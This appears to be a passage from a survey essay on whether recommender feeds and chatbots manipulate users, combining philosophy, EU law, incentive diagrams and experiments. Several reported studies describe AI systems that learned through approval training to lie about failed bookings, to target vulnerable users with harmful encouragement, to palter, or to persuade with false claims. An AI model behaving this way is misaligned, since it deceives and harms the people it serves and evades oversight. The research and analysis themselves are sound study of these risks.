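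Much of this concerns proof. Prosecutors often struggle to prove that a killing was intentional, but nobody concludes that murder does not require intent. Evidence about companies also sometimes comes out. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document stating that the company could tell when teenagers, some as young as 14, felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied having used this to target advertisements. The leak is good evidence of what Facebook could do, but it doesn't settle what anyone there intended, which rather supports Graff's complaint.

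Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction, but objects that their condition depends on explanations that are often unavailable. It may be impossible to explain why a large neural network produced a particular output, and Telos should not be cleared of manipulation just because its algorithm is hard to understand.

This objection confuses two kinds of explanation. It may be impossible to trace, through millions of internal numbers, why the network ranked one party photo above another. But Telos could still test whether Sharely shows party photos before ticket advertisements because the pairing produces clicks. It could train a version that gets no credit for those clicks and see whether the pattern still develops. Likewise, a biologist who doesn't know which genes produce a snake's bands can still show that the snake has them because they scare predators. The objection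 is stronger for people outside Telos, since Alice sees only her own timeline and a regulator may not be able to order a second training run. But their difficulty in finding out whether the condition holds is no reason to think that it doesn't.

### Risk and carelessness

On Graff's alternative account, online influence is wrongful if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. This test doesn't depend on the influencer's intentions or on explaining particular outputs. "Wrongful" here means that there is a moral reason against the influence, which other reasons might outweigh. Graff models the account on negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has done wrong whatever it intended. Someone who exposes people to asbestos has wronged them before anyone knows which of them will fall ill.

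Autonomy in Graff's sense has two parts. A person must be able to act on considerations that really are good reasons, and her decisions must fit reasonably well with her wider commitments and plans. An influence can damage either part by weakening the abilities she needs, or by putting her in circumstances where even someone with those abilities is likely to go wrong.

The requirement of fit explains what may be wrong in Alice's case even if nothing misled her. She had decided to spend some of her evenings learning French. A concert is a good reason to go out, and one missed lesson hardly matters. But if Sharely plays on her insecurity evening after evening, she may never get round to learning French, and may begin to doubt that she is the sort of person who cares about languages. Each of her choices could be reasonable while the pattern defeats a plan she made for herself. Disclosure would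 not necessarily help. Sharely could tell her that her activity suggests an interest in livelier evenings, and she could sincerely agree and still not learn French.

Graff makes the same point by extending Noggle's example of a vivid description of starving children in Rwanda. Suppose the listener has limited money and has decided, after long thought, to give it to the World Wildlife Fund. An acquaintance who knows this and describes the children anyway is interfering with a considered commitment. A feed usually has no record of such commitments, but Graff argues that Telos can still be at fault for disturbing them. A system that detects people's moods with some precision, and plays on them whenever this raises its score, will predictably pull many users away from their plans.

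The risk view handles Brandon's case well as long as he knows nothing. It is less clear how the view applies to a friend who knows that Alice agrees to anything on a Friday and invites her out every week. He takes a predictable and avoidable risk with her French, yet most people would call that friendship rather than manipulation. Graff can reply that the risk must be substantial, since the worry is about influence highly likely to leave people much less autonomous than they would otherwise have been.

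Given that reply, it matters a great deal how users would otherwise have chosen. Nys and Engelen object that accidental features of people's surroundings push them away from rational standards anyway, so one cannot assume that users would have chosen autonomously without the platform. Graff responds that autonomy comes in degrees, and that algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that daily life does not. This is a plausible empirical claim, but Graff presents the examples as illustrations rather than comprehensive evidence, and notes that research on social media and self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive.

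A related proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts an algorithm as manipulative when, and because, its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This also replaces intention with something closer to negligence, but it makes the nature of the influence depend on the designer's conduct. Suppose Mira's company had tested its feed for a year, consulted psychologists, and still failed to notice what the spacing of the clips would do. The feed would not be manipulative on this proposal, although it would affect her exactly as a careless company's feed would. The company's care matters for whether to blame it, but whether the feed manipulated Mira should not depend on that care.

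Pepp and colleagues avoid this by calling the algorithm the manipulator and giving companies a duty to take precautions. Graff avoids it by leaving open whether the influence is manipulation. Carelessness then determines who is at fault, which seems to be the right role for it. Even if Telos is at fault, some of its users may have gained an enthusiasm they have good reason to keep, like the student who came to love geology.

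### Objective or effect in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. "Purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation, but "effect" suggests otherwise. According to the Act's preamble, providers and deployers, the organizations that supply and use a system, need not intend to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and apply the rule to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without any human intending it. That reading would probably cover the engineer's algorithm if the rule's other conditions were met.

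Those other conditions are demanding. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Mira's backpack purchase would almost certainly not be harmful enough, even though the counter deceived her. The clips might qualify if they deprived enough people of enough sleep. A regulator could then order the company to change the feed, but would not have to decide whether Mira's craving deserves any weight when her friend asks what she would like to do this evening.

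## How to tell whether a system gains from changing its users' preferences

To tell whether Mira's feed kept its spacing of the funny clips because of the craving, we need to know how the feed is scored and whether a change in her taste helps raise that score. Computer scientists have studied this question for several years, mostly with diagrams and simulated users.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the score it receives during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence will affect some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On one definition of harm the paper discusses, a system harms a person if they would have been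 better off on balance without its action.

Covertness and harm depend largely on Mira, and the accounts of hidden influence and trickery already cover much of both. Incentive and intent depend on the system, and one can be present without the other. A system may have an incentive but never act on it, because it has too little data or training to learn that influencing users improves its results. Many systems also try actions at random while they learn, so a feed could make a harmful selection once by chance and never repeat it. Requiring intent excludes such accidents. It does not imply that the system has a mind, and Carroll and colleagues insist that it does not excuse the designers either.

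### A diagram of what raises the score

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what around a decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to work out which variables a system could gain by influencing. Each diagram has a decision node for what the system chooses, a utility node for the score, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. The three nodes in a minimal diagram of Mira's feed are the video it shows, her taste, and the minutes she watches. One arrow runs from the video to the minutes, since some videos hold her attention longer than others. Two more arrows form an indirect route, from the video to her taste and from her taste to the minutes.

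A system has a control incentive over a variable when it can raise its score by changing that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows form a path from the decision, through the variable, to the score. Mira's present taste is on such a path. Her taste before she installed the app still affects how long she watches, but it is not on one because no video can change it. If the score did not depend on her taste, any change in her taste would be a side effect.

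The diagram contains no quantities, so it can rule out a control incentive but cannot prove that one exists. For that, one compares two expected scores. One is the score from the system's best decision. The other is the score from the same decision if the variable had the value that some other decision would have given it. In symbols, there is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

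E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the score and E is its expected value.

Users' tastes belong in the diagram even if the software doesn't record them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students with identical records of clicks on articles about student politics. Only one clicked out of an interest in politics, and that student is more likely to click next on an article about the federal government. The students' tastes therefore affect their next clicks despite being absent from the records, and what the students read can change those tastes.

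### Two sessions with Mira

Suppose the feed can open Mira's first session with a documentary or a clip, and she returns for a second session. If it shows a documentary, she watches for 10 minutes and her taste doesn't change, so she watches for another 10 minutes in the second session. If it shows a clip, she watches for only 6 minutes, but the clip changes her taste so that she watches clips for 18 minutes in the second session.

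| First video | Session 1 | Session 2 | Total | Session 2 by her old taste | Total by her old taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Clip | 6 | 18 | 24 | 10 | 16 |

A system that counts only the present session shows the documentary, because 10 minutes is more than 6. If it counts both sessions, it shows the clip, which loses four minutes in the first session but gains eight in the second, for a total of 24 minutes instead of 20.

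The last two columns score the second session as though Mira's taste had not changed. The clip is then worth 6 plus 10, or 16 minutes, and the documentary again scores higher. The definition compares the score of the best decision, 24, with the score of the same decision if Mira had the taste that the documentary would have left her, 16. These scores differ, so a feed that counts both sessions has a control incentive over her taste.

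The figures would be the same for the gamelan if Mira stopped after 6 minutes at first but listened for 18 once she had learned to follow the music. The feed gains as much from teaching her to hear the music as from giving her a craving, so her friend cannot use a control incentive to decide which preference to respect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first exposure scores −100 by the preferences he has at the time, and each later one scores 100, so the system gains from influencing him if it counts at least three steps. The same mathematics can also describe a case where the influence seems desirable.

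Counting only the present session removes the incentive in the table but does not always help. Suppose a misleading headline would keep Mira watching for 12 minutes now, but she would then distrust the feed and watch for only 5 minutes next time. A system that counts only the present session shows the headline, because 12 minutes is more than the documentary's 10. A system that counts both sessions gives the headline a total of 17 minutes and shows the documentary instead. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that a longer horizon gives a system time for more kinds of influence and more time to benefit from them, but can also account for bad effects that a short horizon misses.

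### Selection without planning

Now suppose the feed makes no predictions about Mira's future. The company writes two fixed rules for users like her, one that opens with a documentary and one that opens with a clip, and tries each on half of them in an A/B test. After two sessions, the documentary rule averages 20 minutes and the clip rule averages 24, so the company keeps the clip rule. It can do this without knowing that anyone's taste changed. If the company had compared only the first sessions, it would have kept the documentary rule.

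In an early study of this question, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguished incentives that are present from those that are revealed to a learner. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the learner would tend to pick up that behaviour given enough training, and hidden if it is present but not revealed. They worried that an innocent-looking change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

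One test used a game in which a program's move affects its reward in both the present round and the next. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so steady cooperation averages 0 per round and steady defection averages −0.5. The programs learned only from the present round's reward, and on their own they almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, many programs now learned to cooperate. The reward had not changed, but the outer loop favoured programs whose earlier cooperation had raised their later rewards.

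Even without an outer loop, a learner that counts only immediate reward can learn to act in ways that raise later rewards. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method, the program cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current round's cooperation with points earned by cooperating in the previous round. An engineer who sets the horizon to one session therefore cannot assume that the system will ignore later sessions.

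Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed whose users became more interested in whatever topic it showed them. With the outer loop, the feed predicted clicks better and users' interests drifted faster and further. Among feeds with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those with the outer loop caused more drift than equally accurate feeds without it, so better predictions alone did not explain the drift. Because the drift was built into the simulation, the experiment is evidence about training methods but provides little evidence of how readily real people change.

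Commercial platforms have outer loops too. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust systems that optimize short-term measures, and that this may favour long-term manipulative strategies if they are the most profitable. The same could happen to a chatbot if its maker keeps whichever version users rate highest after a month.

### Side effects, selected effects and planned effects

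A change in Mira's taste is a side effect if it does not help explain why the feed shows what it shows. It is a selected effect if training or testing kept a rule partly because of the change, as the A/B test did. It is a planned effect if the system predicts the change and chooses a video because of that prediction. Selected effects satisfy the explanatory condition that Pepp and colleagues proposed, even without planning.

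A system that plans should behave differently from a fixed rule when circumstances change. Suppose watching the clips no longer alters Mira's taste. A feed that predicts both sessions for each video, and has learned of this change, now expects 16 minutes from the clip and switches to the documentary. The fixed rule keeps showing clips until the company runs another test. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar sign of intent, that a system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence. They add that researchers have not agreed on what counts as planning, and that planning is hard to check for when a system's model of the world is only implicit in its numbers.

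Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test meant to detect both selected and planned effects. It compares the system with a hypothetical copy that goes through the same learning process in a world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the actual system exploits its influence. By this test, Mira's two-session feed exploits its influence, and so does the clip rule if the learning process includes the A/B test.

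Their simulation produced a case on the border between selection and planning. A Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more attached to their own. With left-wing users, the recommender first tested their reactions, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used neither strategy on centrists. This looks like planning, but the program had no explicit model of anyone's opinions. It had learned by trial and error which recommendations led to more clicks in the long run.

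A crude alternative that picked sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar totals. So polarizing people brought little or no advantage over this method, even in a simulation designed to make polarization possible. The recommender still settled on polarizing people every time the researchers retrained it.

A real company would have to run experiments to learn which kind of effect it has. A higher total across the two sessions might not come from a change in taste, since people who watched less the first time might have more time the next day. The company could show clips in the second session to everyone, including those who had started with a documentary. If only the people who had already seen a clip watched for 18 minutes, that would be good evidence that the first clip had changed them. The company still would not know whether they had learned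 to enjoy the clips or just found it harder to stop.

### Scoring as though nothing had changed

The old-taste columns in Mira's table also suggest a remedy. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of the clicks it gets. The recommender then gains nothing from changing those preferences but still gains from serving them.

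*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the idea. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. The system's score counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. In the paper's example, an agent is hurrying towards an ice cream and a person blocks the short path. If the score treats the person as still standing there, the agent gains nothing by pushing them into the river. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

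A system can still change its users' preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. If the clip held Mira for 11 minutes at first, it would be worth 21 by her old taste, so the feed would still show it and change her taste. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar when they reran the simulated news feed of Krueger and colleagues. Their method reduced the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but considerable drift remained, and even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some. They infer that the method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

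The designers also have to decide how long to keep using the old taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if someone became interested in politics on her own, a feed that relied on an outdated model of her would serve her poorly. The designers could update the model before each decision, much as the agent with the ice cream responds to an accident. But if the feed has already given Mira a craving as a side effect, the update records the craving as what she wants.

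Judging a person's life by their initial preferences can even make them worse off. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that judges his whole life by that ambition motivates him to become one. He turns out to hate it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original preferences favored being a poet.

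### Estimating and penalizing the change

Another approach is to predict how a feed will change users' preferences before releasing it, and to penalize it for that change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what earlier recommenders had offered and what users had chosen. The model learned to estimate users' preferences at each step and how they evolve, given an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The researchers could then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

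To judge those changes, they did not try to define a bad one. They picked two reference points that they trusted somewhat more: the preferences a user started with, and those she would have developed with a feed that chose at random, which they called her "natural" shifts. The penalized recommender had to do well by all three standards:

Score = engagement by current preferences + ν₁ · engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ · engagement by "natural" preferences

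Here ν₁ and ν₂ are weights, and the experiments gave all three terms equal weight. The results below come from simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the present, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Counts the future, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
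| Counts the future, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that took the future into account got the most engagement and drove users towards one small region of possible tastes. Judged by their initial preferences, the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The rise in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum.

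A company would not know its users' true preferences, so in practice it matters whether the learned model can stand in for them. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the sum for the dangerous one, the unpenalized recommender. When the researchers trained that recommender on simulated users, the model's estimate was 7.17 and the true figure was 3.36. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting people's tastes, and they did not claim that every real feed offers that opportunity.

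### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran proposed in 2026 to limit the change directly. Let π be the feed's policy, meaning its way of choosing what to show, and let π₀ be a baseline policy for comparison. Let θₜ stand for a person's preferences at time t. The divergence at that time is the distance d between the preferences one would expect under each policy:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

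The feed is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

where B is a budget for total influence, T is the last time step, and δ_max is the most divergence allowed at any one time.

Suppose Mira's appetite for clips, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 2 under the baseline, but with the feed it is 2, 3, 4 and 5 in four successive weeks. The weekly divergences are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a budget of 5 would rule out the feed. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but the formula limits how far they may be from the baseline. If δ_max is 2, a feed could move Mira from 2 to 4 overnight, but a feed that took a year to move her to 5 would fail. Limiting speed would require comparing each week's divergence with the previous week's.

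A bigger difficulty is that the formula treats every change alike. If the baseline is a random feed, Mira would rarely have come across gamelan, and her appetite for it would have stayed near 0. Her real feed raised it to perhaps 8. That is further from the baseline than her craving for clips, so a limit tight enough to prevent the craving would also have prevented her taste for gamelan.

Another baseline can avoid this. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. Compared with a good music teacher, the feed did little that was unusual when it led Mira to gamelan, but its methods were very unusual when it led her to the clips. But choosing the teacher as the baseline already assumes that a taste for gamelan is a welcome kind of change. If the baseline is a rival app full of similar clips, her craving hardly looks unusual. If the baseline is no intervention,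 the standard is whatever she would have become anyway, and Kanwal and Tran accept that this is a poor standard where existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their own proposal was one of the overly cautious ones. It lets a system act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, it permits only doing nothing. It might also prevent Mira's feed from recommending gamelan, because before she could follow the parts, she might have rated three months of it below three months of pop.

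Another option is to ask the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Mira could then request help with unfamiliar music and decline anything designed to keep her up at night. But the company has a financial interest in some of her answers. If it asks only after she starts using the feed, the feed may already have influenced her answers.

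## What experiments show about the means optimized systems use

Simulated users are poor evidence of how readily real people change. Experiments on real people and on working language models are better evidence, but they are easy to overinterpret. An experiment may show that a system used suspect means (such as lies or guilt trips), that people chose or believed something different afterwards, or that they formed a lasting preference. None of these findings implies the others. For example, a fake purchase counter is a suspect means even if it fools nobody, and few people would object to how Mira acquired her lasting love of gamelan.

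For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind measured means and effects separately. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who each stated a view about a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to win them over to one side. In roughly half of these conversations, the researchers also instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. In the others, they instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

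Another AI model searched Gemini's replies on public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had instructed Gemini to use them and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. Both versions of Gemini changed more opinions on public policy than the cards did, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the two. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, perhaps because Gemini used such appeals when people resisted. In the investment task, people who talked to either version were also more likely than card readers to stake a small bonus on their choice.

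Noggle considers trying to make someone feel unfounded guilt manipulative even if the attempt fails. A failed attempt produces no new preference, so there is nothing for a test of preferences to examine. We also cannot tell from this experiment whether the opinions that did change stayed changed, because the researchers measured them right after the conversation and then explained the deception.

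### Training a chatbot for approval

Gemini had instructions to argue for one side. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot trained only to please its users would develop manipulative tactics. They started with a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on that feedback.

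In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to respond badly when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training, it often told them that the booking had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users describe an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some of them reward the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background details about their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

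The false booking is an easy case for most accounts because it is a trick, it is hidden, and training favoured it partly because users believed it. The remark about the weather is harder, because it may be true and bad weather is a reason to stay at home. On Klenk's account it is still manipulative, because training favoured such remarks for their effect on ratings, whether or not they told the user anything useful. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot mostly stopped lying about bookings and instead put people off travelling, which a filter that looks for false statements will miss.

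The researchers also let the trained chatbot write private notes before replying. In these notes, it nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while recommending deception for the user's own benefit. Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answers, so the notes may not show intent. The experiment is good evidence of what training on approval can produce, but it provides none about what people come to want, because no real person talked to the chatbot.

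Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured something close to the indifference that Klenk describes, by turning Frankfurt's idea of bullshit into a score:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it tells the user the statement is true. The probability is estimated from the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to four statements. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the opposite, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because consistent lying also requires keeping track of the truth. If it asserts one likely statement and one unlikely one and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

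Liang and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that evaluators rate highly. In a simulated shop, a customer asks whether the cheapest product has some feature. When the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, one model claimed the product had it 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the assistant had no information either way, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The index, which measures how little a model's claims depend on its own estimates, rose by 0.285, though the models had not become much more confused about the products.

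More than 80 per cent of the trained model's replies received the top rating. But the training also made "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead, more common and more harmful. The associated drop in the value of evaluators' purchases grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. The Bullshit Index is not designed to detect paltering. A salesman who says only true things, chosen for their effect, scores close to 0, although Klenk would call him indifferent to reasons. The customers' position resembles Mira's with the backpack. They want a product because of a false belief about it, and the desire should fade once they open the box.

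### Persuading with facts, some of them false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models persuaded people most effectively by giving them information. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models' instructions at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

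Claims were less accurate when the models gave more information. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The researchers also optimized some models directly for persuasion. A separate model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted change. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

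The accounts of manipulation differ on which of such a system's replies are manipulative. On trickery accounts, only the false statistics are. On the indifference account, all of the replies are, because the system chose them for their predicted effect and would have sent a false claim as readily as a true one. Raz's account, the loosest of the bypassing accounts, gives little reason to object to the true claims, since people were weighing evidence about the question they were considering.

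The false claims may have contributed little to persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. This suggests that the falsehoods were mostly a by-product of making so many claims. The test with invented information was rather weak, however, because the instruction barely increased inaccuracy.

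Even if falsehoods add nothing on average, they may matter a great deal to a particular person. The researchers estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of features would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, and that nearly 30 per cent of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. Someone who changed her mind because of one of these false claims is no better placed than Mira with her fake counter, while someone who was moved by the other fifteen or so may have good grounds for her new opinion. To tell them apart, researchers would have to correct the false claims and measure how far each person's opinion moved back.

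In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers asked people who had become less convinced of a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI what had persuaded them. Of the 584 people whose answers were coded, the overwhelming majority mentioned facts, evidence or logic tailored to their own case. This is decent evidence that they were responding to what they took to be reasons. But someone persuaded by an invented statistic would give the same answer, so these explanations don't show whether the facts were real.

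A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change in opinion. But agreeing with a statement about policy does not mean wanting something enough to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conversations that changed attitudes more were not the ones that changed behaviour more. In one of its studies, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. So if a company defends its persuasive chatbot by pointing out that it mostly supplies facts, that may explain how the chatbot changes opinions but not how it gets people to sign petitions.

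The question matters more as models improve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### What two studies of a real feed found

Twitter, now called X, gave researchers an unusually good comparison because its users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one showing the newest posts from accounts they followed. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 users and asked the users about each tweet (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The engagement feed's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied), and more hostility towards the other political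 side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side.

Users said they wanted tweets like those in the engagement feed very slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had shown that the engagement feed kept people on the site longer. The political tweets are therefore a little like Mira's clips, which hold her attention but get two stars.

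It is harder to say whether the angry tweets tricked anyone. On Noggle's account, that depends on whether the anger fitted what the tweets were about, and some political news deserves anger. Users' stated wishes are not obviously a better guide. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection became less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from users' opponents and less hostility towards users' own side. The study also didn't follow users over time, so it did not measure whether their dislike of the other side lasted beyond the survey.

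In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid American users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties did not change. Among those who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on political views.

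One explanation is that the algorithm's influence lasts partly through the accounts people followed while using it. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Users who stopped seeing those posts might or might not return to their old views within a month.

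The experiment also compared different people, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same group. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that these users may differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

The study provides nearly the opposite kind of evidence about manipulation from the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It found that real people's attitudes changed, but it revealed little about whether the means were ones a theory of manipulation could object to. The algorithm showed more posts from activists and far fewer from news organizations. A user could have changed her mind because of a careful argument in one of those posts or because of a lie, and the average effect would look the same.

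### Wanting more and liking less

The best evidence of a want forming over several weeks comes from AI companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a language model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal workings. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had their own experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

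People initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Their sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. At the end, people who had used a warm version were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation. The warm versions had not made them less lonely or improved their emotional health. Across the study, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would produce one extra person with this pattern.

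People's sense that the AI understood them also declined. Kirk and colleagues give this as their reply to the objection that ordinary friendships, too, lose their novelty while the attachment deepens. On Noggle's account, a desire that grows while liking declines probably falls short of the ideal, since a person who likes something less each week seems to have less reason to want it. This pattern is also the closest thing in these experiments to Mira's craving. The warm versions' claims to have had experiences raise a separate worry about trickery, although the study was not designed to separate the effect of those claims from that of the jokes.

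Because the researchers chose how warm the AI would be, this experiment does not show that an optimizing system would have made the same choice. It does give some reason to expect so, since warmth is most appealing in short, separate conversations, and companies usually train chatbots on ratings of those. The later craving would then be a side effect of the training, unless the company also kept whichever version brought the most people back after a month. Kirk and colleagues measured the craving at the end of the four weeks, just as people were losing access to the AI, so the study does not show how many still felt it later.

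### What people do when they learn the cause

None of the experiments so far asked people what they thought of their new opinion or desire once they knew where it came from. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closer in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them reconsider that choice.

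| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books | Change in share keeping the book, after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
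| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

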